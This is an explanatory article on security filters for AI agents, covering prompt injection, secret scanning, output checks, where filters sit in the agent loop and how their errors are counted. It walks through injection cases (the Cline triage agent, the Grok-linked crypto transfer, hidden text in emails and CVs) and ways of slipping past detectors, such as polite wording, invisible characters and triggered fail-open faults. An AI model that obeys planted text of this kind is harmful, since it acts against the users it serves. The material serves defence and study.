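# Open-source security filters for AI agents: screening inputs, finding leaked credentials and checking outputs

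## What the filters protect and how their errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as an email search or a command line, reads what they return, and repeats this until it has finished a task. Security filters, which vendors often sell as guardrails, check the text going into and out of the model. They look for instructions that an outsider has planted in something the agent reads, for credentials such as passwords and API keys in the wrong place, and for harmful outputs or actions. Some are commercial services, but many are open-source programs or small models that anyone can download and run. All of them miss some real attacks and block some harmless work, so anyone who installs one needs to know what it protects and how to count its errors.

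### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their email and put the due date in the calendar. The program around the model, called the harness, does everything except generate the model's text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an email assistant works in much the same way.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to run a tool (a tool call). Here the model returns a call for an email search. The harness runs the search, appends the result (the tool output) to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. With the invoice in its context, the model returns a call to create a calendar entry. The harness creates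 the entry, appends the calendar's confirmation and queries the model a third time. The model then returns a final message telling the user that the date is in the calendar, and the turn ends.

The email search brought strangers' text into the prompt. The plumber wrote the invoice, and the search may also have returned messages from anyone else who knows the user's address. Web pages, shared files and product reviews can bring in strangers' text too, and so, less obviously, can the list of tools. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, and Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools during a conversation. Whoever runs the server therefore writes part of the prompt. Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, text that entered with the first search is still in the prompt when the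 model chooses its third action.

Data can leave through any tool call that reaches the outside world, such as an email, a calendar invitation to an outside guest, or a web request, since a web address can contain data. It can also leave through the final message if that message contains an image for the user's screen to load or a link for the user to click. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible routes "almost limitless". Even without an attacker, each query sends the full prompt to whoever hosts the model, along with any password that was in a file the agent opened.

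### Prompt injection and why it works

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads, so it reaches the model without the attacker using the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

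Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. Someone who jailbreaks a model wants it to produce what its maker forbids, and the result mostly embarrasses the maker. Prompt injection harms the person the agent works for, and the planted request may look innocent. "Forward this invoice to accounts" breaks no rule about forbidden content, so a filter trained to recognise such content is unlikely to stop it. Products do not separate the two attacks cleanly. Prompt Guard 1, for example, is an early detector from Meta, meaning a small classifier trained to score text for prompt injection. It gives separate probabilities for injection and jailbreak, but Meta adds them to get its score for indirect injection, according to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026).

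The model can obey the email, even though the user's request is in a different part of the prompt, because it receives the whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens. Bolin lists four roles that label prompt items, in descending order of priority (system, developer, user, assistant), and tool outputs have their own item type. But these labels are also tokens. Training can make the model give some of them more weight, though nothing in the model's design forces it to. As Liu puts it, an agent cannot tell instructions from data "by position alone".

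David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the values, so the database never executes a value. A language model has no such internal separation and only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a comparably complete fix, and that developers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit the damage it can do when confused.

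### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up a second agent in December 2025 to sort bug reports on its public GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker could put instructions in a report's title and get the agent to run their code. The agent's permissions were narrow, but it shared a storage cache with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, and an attacker could use the cache to reach that job's publishing tokens.

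The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the vulnerability on January 1. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9, then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On February 17 an unknown party used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source project, on users' machines. The release remained available for about eight hours.

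Cline lost a credential and, for those hours, control over what its users installed. The harm could have been much greater, but Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data, and Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs also rated the overall impact as low (The Hacker News, 2026). No one has publicly shown that the intruder got the token by prompt injection. Cline describes the hole and the misuse of the token but doesn't prove that one led to the other, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the actor "reportedly" took that route. If the intruder did use prompt injection, the token never passed through the sorting agent's conversation, so a filter looking for credentials there would have found nothing. A check on incoming bug reports or outgoing shell commands might have caught the attack.

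### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Each is ordinary by itself, and an email assistant has all three by design. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent read private data and send it out. The theft fails if any one of the three properties is missing. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, a single tool that could read public bug reports, read private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

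Willison wrote mainly for people who connect tools themselves. A vendor can fix a data leak in its own product, usually by blocking the route by which data leaves, but no vendor oversees a user's combination of tools from several sources, each harmless on its own.

The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent that can spend money or delete files can do damage without access to private data. In May 2026 an attacker posted a Morse code message on X that led two linked agents, xAI's Grok and the wallet bot Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attack leaked no secrets and needed only untrusted text and a tool that could transfer money. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reported that the wallet service later said about 80% of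 the money had been returned.

### Three jobs for a filter

The first job is to screen inputs. In the invoice example, a filter reads the emails the search returned before the harness adds them to the prompt. The filter may be a detector or a judge (a general language model prompted to decide whether a text or action is acceptable).

Finding secrets, meaning credentials that grant access, requires separate tools. A secret scanner searches text for these strings and can redact them, replacing each with a marker before the text is passed on. Secrets can leak even when no one has attacked anything. If the email search also returned a message containing the user's bank password, the password would go to the model's host and into every later step.

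Output checks cover the text an agent writes and the actions it is about to take. For example, an agent working on a calendar task has little reason to email an unknown address, so a check on tool calls can block the email even if the planted instruction behind it got past the input screen.

All these filters depend on detecting the bad item. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data, or design the system so that untrusted text cannot steer actions even if the attack goes undetected. David C puts most weight on design and warns readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Detectors remain popular because, as Liu notes, they require no change to the agent or the model.

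### Counting the errors

A filter can be wrong in two ways, and a small table of counts keeps them apart. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a library for running open detectors, tested several of them in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* on 11,250 emails with planted instructions and 11,248 harmless prompts. The attacks came from BIPIA, a public benchmark of indirect injections. For the detector PIGuard, the published scores work out to roughly these counts:

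| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with an attack | 10,800 | 450 | 11,250 |
| Harmless prompts | 2,870 | 8,378 | 11,248 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the filter flags (10,800 of 11,250, or 96%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (2,870 of 11,248, or about a quarter). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks (10,800 of 13,670, or 79%). The same measures apply to secret scanners, with real credentials counted in place of attacks.

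Precision is the measure most likely to mislead, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. Mozilla.ai ran PIGuard again on 22,550 attacks hidden in tables, with the same harmless prompts. Precision rose to 88%, but only because there were twice as many attacks as before. PIGuard caught a slightly smaller share of them and raised about as many false alarms.

Real traffic shifts the mix the other way, toward harmless items. If, for illustration, one tool output in a thousand carries an injection and PIGuard keeps the rates in the table, then out of 100,000 outputs it would catch 96 of the 100 attacks and flag about 25,500 harmless items. Fewer than one flag in 250 would be correct. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching 96 attacks. False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads 20 tool outputs per task and each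 has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless tasks will hit at least one. A deployment that drops flagged outputs or halts for a human may then fail to complete the task.

Most detectors return a score, and the filter flags an item when its score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-positive rate. Detectors balanced the two very differently in Mozilla.ai's results. One from the company Deepset caught nearly every attack email but, by the same calculation, flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Another, Harm Guard, flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts but missed more than half of the attacks. Liu therefore compares detectors by their detection rates when each threshold is set to allow 1% false positives.

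Even that figure applies only to a fixed set of attacks. Willison is scornful of guardrail vendors who advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep rewording an attack until the filter misses it, so Liu treats benchmark detection rates as upper bounds.

### What "open" can mean

Vendors and researchers use "open" to mean several different things. Open code means anyone can read and change the program, but the program may depend on a model that outsiders can't inspect. For example, the Codex harness is open source but normally sends its prompts to OpenAI's servers. Open weights means anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machine, so the text being screened need not go to another company. Users can download licence-gated weights only after accepting the owner's terms, and sometimes only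 after the owner approves their request. Six of the fifteen detectors in Liu's comparison were gated this way, including all three of Meta's, and the owner of another detector never granted access.

Training data is the part of a detector least often made public. Liu found only two detectors whose makers had published enough to audit. PIGuard's makers had released its training examples, and Horizon-Labs had released the script that assembles its detector's training set from public sources. In PIGuard's training data, Liu found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, the benchmark Mozilla.ai used for its attack emails, so PIGuard's 96% in the table above is partly a score on material it was trained on.

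## Choosing where in the agent's loop to put a filter

A filter can check only the text and actions that pass through it, so its position limits what it can catch, however accurate it is. Developers usually put filters in one of four places: around the model call, at a hook in the harness, in a gateway on the network, or in the operating system. A filter close to the model has the most information about what the agent is trying to do. A filter in the operating system covers more of the agent's actions but has little information for judging whether they make sense.

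### A wrapper around the model call

The simplest filter is a library that replaces the function an application uses to call the model. In *OpenAI Guardrails*, Cankurt describes one such library, an open-source Python package that wraps OpenAI's client and checks the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI also supplies an agent class with the checks attached for developers who use its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

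A wrapper can read the full prompt, including every tool output so far, and the full reply. It can screen the plumber's invoice before the model reads it and inspect the calendar entry the model proposes. It can't observe what a tool does while running. It protects only the calls that go through it, so a second agent using the ordinary client is unprotected. Installing the wrapper takes a few lines, but the operator must control the agent's code.

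Some libraries wrap individual tools instead. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested Oathpost, which applies one policy at several points in the agent's loop. Its tool wrapper received every argument and the tool's definition, but not the network address the tool would contact.

### When the Agents SDK runs its checks

OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains when the Agents SDK runs each of its three kinds of check. An input check runs on the user's initial message, and only for the first agent in a workflow. An output check runs on the final answer, and only for the agent that produces it. A tool check runs every time the agent calls the tool it is attached to, either before the tool starts or after it returns.

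In the invoice example, the input check would read only the user's harmless request. A planted instruction would arrive later, in the result of the email search, and only a check on that tool's output would catch it before the model read it. The output check would read the final message only after the agent had created the calendar entry. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers who want to check every custom tool call to put the validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

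However, tool checks apply only to function tools, which the developer defines in code. They don't run on tools that OpenAI hosts, or on the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, applying patches and controlling a computer. These built-in tools are among the most powerful an agent can have. According to OpenAI, the checks also don't run on handoffs, in which one agent passes the task to another.

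By default, an input check runs in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but the agent may already have called tools when the check fails, and stopping the run won't undo actions such as sending an email. In blocking mode, the model doesn't start until the check has passed. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky. An agent that can send money should therefore use blocking mode, but a parallel check is fine for one that only answers questions from a public manual, because a late failure wastes little more than some tokens.

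### A hook in the harness

If the harness supports hooks, an operator can add a check without changing the agent's code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operator names a program in a settings file, and the harness runs it before or after tool calls.

Anthropic's reference for these hooks uses the example of a shell command that deletes a folder. Before running the command, the harness sends the program a description of the call, including the tool's name and arguments. If the program rejects the call, the harness cancels the command and gives the model the reason. If the program returns no decision, the command must still pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules. The hooks also run when a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, calls a tool.

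The program receives the command's text but no record of what the command does, so if the command starts a script, the hook may have only the script's name to check. The pattern that selects which shell commands trigger a hook is also best-effort, so Anthropic recommends the permission system for hard rules. A hook is easy to install because it needs only a script and a settings entry. Users can disable hooks they configured themselves, but administrators can set hooks that users can't turn off.

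### A gateway for model or tool traffic

A gateway is a separate service that agents send their traffic through. One gateway can apply the same policy to many agents, including some whose code the operator can't change. But someone has to run the service and make sure every agent uses it.

A model gateway can read the same prompts and replies as a wrapper. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can run a check before the model call, alongside it or after the reply. As LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* notes, a check that runs alongside the call can block it but can't mask anything. By then the model already has the original text.

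A tool gateway usually sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It can inspect each call it forwards, but normally not the conversation that led to the call. For example, it might block an email to a forbidden address, but it couldn't easily detect that the user had asked only for a calendar entry. It also can't detect tool calls that bypass it.

A rule can also stop applying when the operator moves it to a gateway. One of Shaw's policies restricted the network addresses an agent could contact. When a call arrived without an address, the policy service marked the rule "not applicable" and allowed the call. An operator who used that rule behind a gateway with no address settings would have had no control over destinations. Shaw's other network placement, a proxy for the agent's web traffic, received the destination but not the tool's definition.

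Gateways also affect how well the agent works. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways on 524 tasks and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Four gateways gave the model every tool description at the start, so token use grew with the number of tools. The other three let the agent search for tools, which kept token use nearly constant. With GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested, the search-based gateways also completed more tasks when there were many irrelevant tools. They also let fewer indirect attacks succeed, almost entirely because they resisted malicious tools better. With the weaker GPT-5.1, the gateways that gave the model every description kept their lead in task success.

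A separate service also takes time to respond. On Shaw's laptop, the median decision took 92 milliseconds through the MCP gateway and 44 milliseconds through a hook.

### Monitoring in the operating system

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls files, processes and network connections. A filter there can cover a program's effects no matter which tool call started the program. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source filter of this kind for Linux. The filter can refuse an operation, kill the process responsible or explain the rule to the agent.

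In a test on 190 replayed pieces of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three filters at the tool-call level each detected between 34% and 40%. Most of the difference came from cases where the tool call looked harmless and the forbidden effect happened inside a program it started. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 pieces of work that followed the rules. Nearly all of these errors came from rules that a language model had written too broadly.

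ActPlane works with program names, file paths and network addresses. It does not inspect file contents, so it can't tell whether a document contains a password. It also has to run on the same machine as the agent, and a privileged process must load it before the agent starts. It slowed replayed agent work by 1.9% and compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job, by up to 8.4%.

### How much each placement covers

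To measure these differences, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares eight control designs across 15 kinds of path by which an agent's action can take effect. For each combination, it works out whether the action would pass a point where the control could check it. The table gives the number of paths that each design always checks.

| Design | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
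|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | Contents of forwarded tool calls |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | Contents of forwarded tool calls |
| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | Contents of forwarded tool calls |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context and forwarded requests |
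| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | System events, such as file access and network connections |

Blocking direct network access closes another path without checking the actions on it. Some other paths count as checked only if the operator sets up the deployment a particular way.

The counts don't measure what share of an agent's activity a filter checks. A plain gateway may check most of what an agent does if the agent works almost entirely through remote tools, but it would check much less of the work of a coding agent that mostly runs local programs. Even so, gateways were the largest group among the deployed products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, and ActPlane was the only deployed kernel-level filter they identified.

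Every design below the kernel misses the same five paths, which are broadly effects that happen without a tool call passing through the harness at that moment. Adding a gateway to harness permissions gives the operator more detail about some tool calls but covers none of the five. A kernel filter can cover four of them, and covers the fifth only if it monitors the right events. Its one definite gap is tools that work purely in the harness's memory, which harness permissions do check.

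To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions under each design, without a language model in the loop. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and they compared its record with the control's log. They counted an action as bypassed if it took effect without the control having made a decision about it. The results matched the predictions, but the actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for the other 11 rest on analysis alone.

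When tested, harness permissions with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, which runs in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions. It missed all seven tool calls because it didn't monitor the relevant events, so it covered less than a kernel control can. By these counts, using both would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, which is a good argument for combining a harness control with a kernel one. Installing ActPlane may take some work, though, because it loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

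An action counts as "checked" if it reached a point where the control could decide whether to allow it. A badly written policy may still allow an action it should block. The study measured coverage and left tests against real attacks to future work.

### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a filter gives no usable answer, perhaps because its server is down or its script has crashed. The action then goes ahead if the filter fails open and stops if it fails closed.

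Failing open keeps the agent working. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes rule-based checks on tool calls that fail open so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, fails closed, so the robot may be unable to continue its mission when the network is down. A few emergency actions, such as stopping, can remain available. Similarly, an email assistant could keep drafting messages but be unable to send them until the filter works again.

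Failing open is harder to justify when someone is attacking the agent, because the attacker may be able to cause the failure. Five of Shaw's 1,360 generated test cases contained an argument that Oathpost's hook couldn't process, and the hook never consulted the policy service about these calls. With the default setting, it didn't stop them or record a decision, and only a counter of missing records went up. Whether a call then ran depended on the coding agent's own permissions. An attacker might be able to trigger such a fault by planting text that influences which arguments the agent chooses. Shaw built Oathpost and tested no other system, so the study doesn't show how common this fault is.

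Failing open is common more generally. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and compared the safeguards that each model call needed with those in the code. It found 130 safeguards that conflicted with what was needed, 57 of them because they failed open. One was in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy. The code for this check can finish in six ways, and five of them allow the call. If the model's reply is empty, for example, the code returns an ordinary approval instead of an error, so two later safeguards that would block the call on an error are not triggered.

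The default response to a filter failure can differ even within one product. LiteLLM's connection to a filter from the company Gray Swan fails open, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*. Its connection to PromptGuard (a hosted service, not Meta's detector) fails closed. Fiddler, another filter vendor, by default blocks a request if its service is unreachable but allows it if a check inside the service fails. In Claude Code, a tool call normally continues to the permission rules if a hook crashes or times out, unless the operator sets the hook to block on failure. For authorised cybersecurity work, where agents handle especially risky tools, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed whenever a review times out or is unavailable.

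### Proving that a filter is live

An action can be approved without the filter having run. Arcjet's *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* makes this point about the company's own security product, because a direct call to its checking function fails open, allowing the action if an error prevents the check. An operator can test whether a filter is working by sending an action that it must refuse. Toyoda and colleagues did this before every test, since a control that has started may not be enforcing anything yet. They began measuring only after the control had refused the action and the refusal had appeared in its log.

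The test action should be harmless if it gets through. For the email assistant, it could be a blank message to an address that the operator owns and the policy forbids. Operators should repeat the test at every placement and for every rule they depend on, because a rule that works in the harness may never apply at the gateway.

They should also test what happens when the filter breaks. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests setting a hook to block on failure, leaving out its script, and asking the agent to list the files in a folder. The harness should refuse to run the command. Without that setting, the command runs even though the policy never did, and a mistyped path in the settings file has the same effect. Exit codes, the numbers programs return when they finish, can also let an action through by mistake. Most Unix programs return 1 to report a failure, but a Claude Code hook that returns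 1 normally lets the action continue. To block it, the hook has to return 2 or print an explicit refusal.

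## How input filters find and remove planted instructions

Suppose the plumber's email contains an extra sentence, in white text on a white background, politely asking for a copy of the invoice to be sent to an outside address. The user can't see the sentence, but the email search returns it with the rest of the email. It makes no threats and doesn't mention the user's instructions. An input filter can examine the email in up to four stages: cleaning up the text, comparing it with fixed rules, scoring it with a trained classifier, and asking a judge to assess it. The later stages need more computing power but can recognise a wider range of wording.

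### Cleaning up the text

Normalisation converts a tool output into plain text for the later stages to check. The filter decodes encoded text such as Base64, removes invisible characters, and strips markup such as HTML tags. Invisible characters can break up a word so that a rule no longer matches it, even though a language model may still interpret it correctly. In the invoice email, the filter removes the tags that turn the sentence white, leaving ordinary text.

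Stripping markup also reduces false alarms. When Liu removed it from harmless README files, the introductory pages of software projects, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Liu also tested PIGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work with email, banking, travel and Slack. Removing the field names from the benchmark's tool outputs cut the false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left the detection rate almost unchanged. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3% of the attacks.

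Normalisation can remove characters that the agent needs. Web addresses and file paths contain many of the characters that a broad clean-up would strip, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such cleaning lowered attack success but made the agent much less useful. Even invisible characters have legitimate uses, for example in Persian spelling. A filter can check a cleaned copy and pass on the original, but then the agent reads something slightly different from what the filter approved.

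### Pattern rules

A pattern rule flags text that matches a fixed description, such as a particular phrase. Rules run almost instantly, and anyone can read a rule to see why it flagged something. But a rule written to catch demands to ignore earlier instructions won't match a polite request to forward an invoice.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a rule-based filter that makes no model calls. It removes forged conversation turns, passages formatted to look as if the user or the system wrote them. It also replaces three other kinds of text with a placeholder: passages wrapped in AgentDojo's standard attack template, text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. The planted sentence in the invoice email would probably get through, because it doesn't address the agent or dictate a call. The rule about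 bank accounts could also remove a plumber's legitimate notice of new payment details.

With SPILLWAY in place, no attack using AgentDojo's standard template redirected an action to the attacker's target, across three models and four kinds of task. One rule targets that template, so the result is little evidence of how the rules would handle other wording. SPILLWAY also checks where each action is going, which doesn't depend on recognising the planted text.

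### A trained classifier

A trained classifier can flag wording that no one wrote a rule for. Most open detectors are encoders, small language models that score a text instead of writing a reply. The detector splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers, layer by layer, according to the surrounding tokens. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the text is an attack, and the filter compares this probability with its threshold. Training on a large set of labelled harmless and malicious examples adjusts the detector's parameters so that it gives the correct labels higher probabilities.

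Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, both built on versions of DeBERTa, an open encoder from Microsoft. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta trained the 86M model on attacks in English and other languages, while the 22M model suits developers who need only English and have little computing power. The smaller model stops slightly fewer attacks. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the training data included synthetic injections and attacks from Meta's tests of earlier versions. Meta also modified the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to resist attacks that insert spaces or break words into fragments.

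Ordinary training penalises a detector for giving the correct label a low probability. Meta added a second penalty based on energy, a number that is calculated from the model's raw scores and becomes more negative as they grow. Penalising very negative energy on harmless text discourages the model from fitting its harmless training examples too closely. Meta says this made the detector much more precise on unfamiliar kinds of text.

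In *InjecGuard*, which uses PIGuard's earlier name, Li and Liu (2024) focused on detectors that flag text for containing particular words. They had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", and then checked the sentences by hand. The first Prompt Guard let fewer than 1% of them through.

To train their own detector, Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets. These contained few attacks in formats such as CSV files, so they had GPT-4o-mini write more in 17 formats, including emails, tables and web pages. The resulting training set had 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 attacks. After training a first version, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector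 from scratch with the sentences added. The retrained detector passed 87% of the 339 test sentences, up from 64%. Continuing to train the first version instead of starting over raised the share only to 68%.

Those sentences are more like what people type than what tools return. In Liu's tests, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password.

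Detectors can also miss attacks that lack the usual wording. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated tool outputs. When the planted text included an emphatic instruction to disregard everything else, the detector cut the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent follows the planted instructions, from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without that wording, it cut the rate only from 34.4% to 33.8%. Prompt Guard 2 might well miss the polite sentence in the invoice email too.

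A company can train a classifier for a single application. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes one built at JPMorgan for a tool that searches financial reports. The researchers took 500 harmless queries from the tool's logs and had a language model write attacks in the same style. A second model tried to tell the fakes from real queries, and the researchers used its explanations to improve the first model's prompt. On 581 real queries, the resulting classifier scored 0.92 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall for both classes, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 working from a prompt. JPMorgan's definition of an attack was partly specific to the application, which may explain some of the gap. The test covered only what users typed, not what tools returned.

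### Splitting long text

An encoder's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. For Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, this is 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 English words. Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The filter can then use the highest segment score for the whole text, as Liu did, since one planted sentence is enough to make an email dangerous. If the filter averaged the scores instead, the low scores of harmless segments could hide that sentence in a long email.

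Using the highest segment score makes false alarms more likely in long text, because each segment adds another chance of one, as each tool output does in a task. Splitting the text can also cut a planted sentence in two, so some detectors use overlapping segments.

Other detectors come with no instructions for splitting long inputs. Liu followed each maker's documentation, which for most detectors, including PIGuard, meant cutting off long inputs at the end of the window, so the detector never checked the rest. An operator who installs one of these detectors has to add the splitting.

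### A judge that also reads the user's request

Whether the planted sentence is suspicious depends on what the user asked for. Forwarding the invoice has nothing to do with adding a date to a calendar, but it would be reasonable if the user had told the agent to do whatever the plumber's email asked. Fixed rules can't easily make this distinction, and most detectors don't receive the user's request. A judge's prompt can include both the request and the tool output.

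Liu built two such judges from open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Liu asked each model whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" served as a score, so each judge could have a threshold like any other detector. At 1% false positives, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors did.

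The wording of a judge's prompt may limit which attacks the judge catches. Liu's prompt was about actions, and on BIPIA one judge caught more than 60% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. Liu didn't try other wordings.

Judges are also slow. In Li and Liu's 2024 timings, their detector took about 15 milliseconds per text and GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Uber, where the user waits for one check before the agent starts and another before it replies. The paper adds that a judge needs a written description of the agent's job, which someone must update whenever the agent gets a new tool or data source.

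A judge reads the attacker's text, so a planted instruction might take over the judge as well as the agent. This was rare with the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-4.1, but the same model missed only 0.13% of injected outputs when prompted to look for them. However, those attacks targeted the agent, not the judge.

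A judge can also err because the user's request is vague. When a user asked only to pay a bill, the judge in Lim and colleagues' system approved a transfer to the attacker's account. They prevented this by never using the judge to assess a recipient named in text that the rules had removed.

### Marking text as data

The harness can mark all untrusted text as data and tell the model not to obey anything in it, instead of looking for planted instructions. Microsoft researchers named this technique spotlighting in 2024 and described three versions. Delimiting puts markers before and after the text. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text. Encoding converts the text into a form such as Base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

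*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) cites a fall in attack success from over 50% to under 2% with spotlighting. Delimiting alone did much worse in later tests on AgentDojo, reducing attack success only from 42.2% to 32.1% with GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) and from 54.5% to 51.5% with GPT-4.1 (Shi and colleagues). Neither group tested datamarking or encoding.

Repeating the user's request after the tool output worked better, cutting the attack success rate to 21.8% and 29.9% in the same two tests. With no attack present, Wang and colleagues' agent completed about as many tasks as before. Both techniques add little enough overhead to use alongside a filter, but they leave the planted sentence in the prompt, and the model may still follow it.

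### Deleting only the planted text

A sanitiser deletes the suspect passage and passes on the rest, so the agent still receives the invoice and its due date.

CommandSans is an encoder that classifies each token separately and deletes those that belong to an instruction for an AI system. It should leave instructions to people alone. If an email asks its human reader to submit an application and then tells the reader's email assistant to forward bank statements, only the second request should be deleted. Das and colleagues chose a small encoder because it can't follow instructions, including an attacker's. To train the basic version, they had GPT-4 label 4,000 samples from ordinary datasets of instructions and tool use, with no malicious examples. An extended version added 5,431 synthetic tool outputs containing attacks.

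The sentence in the invoice email is a hard case for CommandSans, because one person might easily have written it to another. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that a tool of this kind might also wrongly delete the commanding language common in legal and financial documents, but presents this as an untested hypothesis.

PromptArmor, a system by Shi and colleagues, prompts a general-purpose language model to check a tool output for injections and copy out any it finds. Models often change spaces or punctuation when copying, so the program searches the original for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them, and deletes the match.

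Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean outputs. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injected outputs. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its prompt, it missed only 16%, but its false alarm rate rose from almost zero to 11%. The smallest open-weight Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean outputs, while the 32-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

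DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, writes out a clean copy of the text. It is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that receives both the user's request and the tool output. Its training data came from about 19,000 ordinary examples, each pairing a request with some data. Wang and colleagues used each example once unchanged and three times with a simulated attack, made by inserting a request from another example. Training minimised this quantity:

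−log p(clean text | user's request, received text)

DataFilter is trained to give a higher probability to the exact harmless text. Early versions sometimes deleted an attack and then made up a continuation, so Wang and colleagues added training examples that end abruptly. Rewriting can also break structured data, so DataFilter cleans each field separately and then reassembles the structure.

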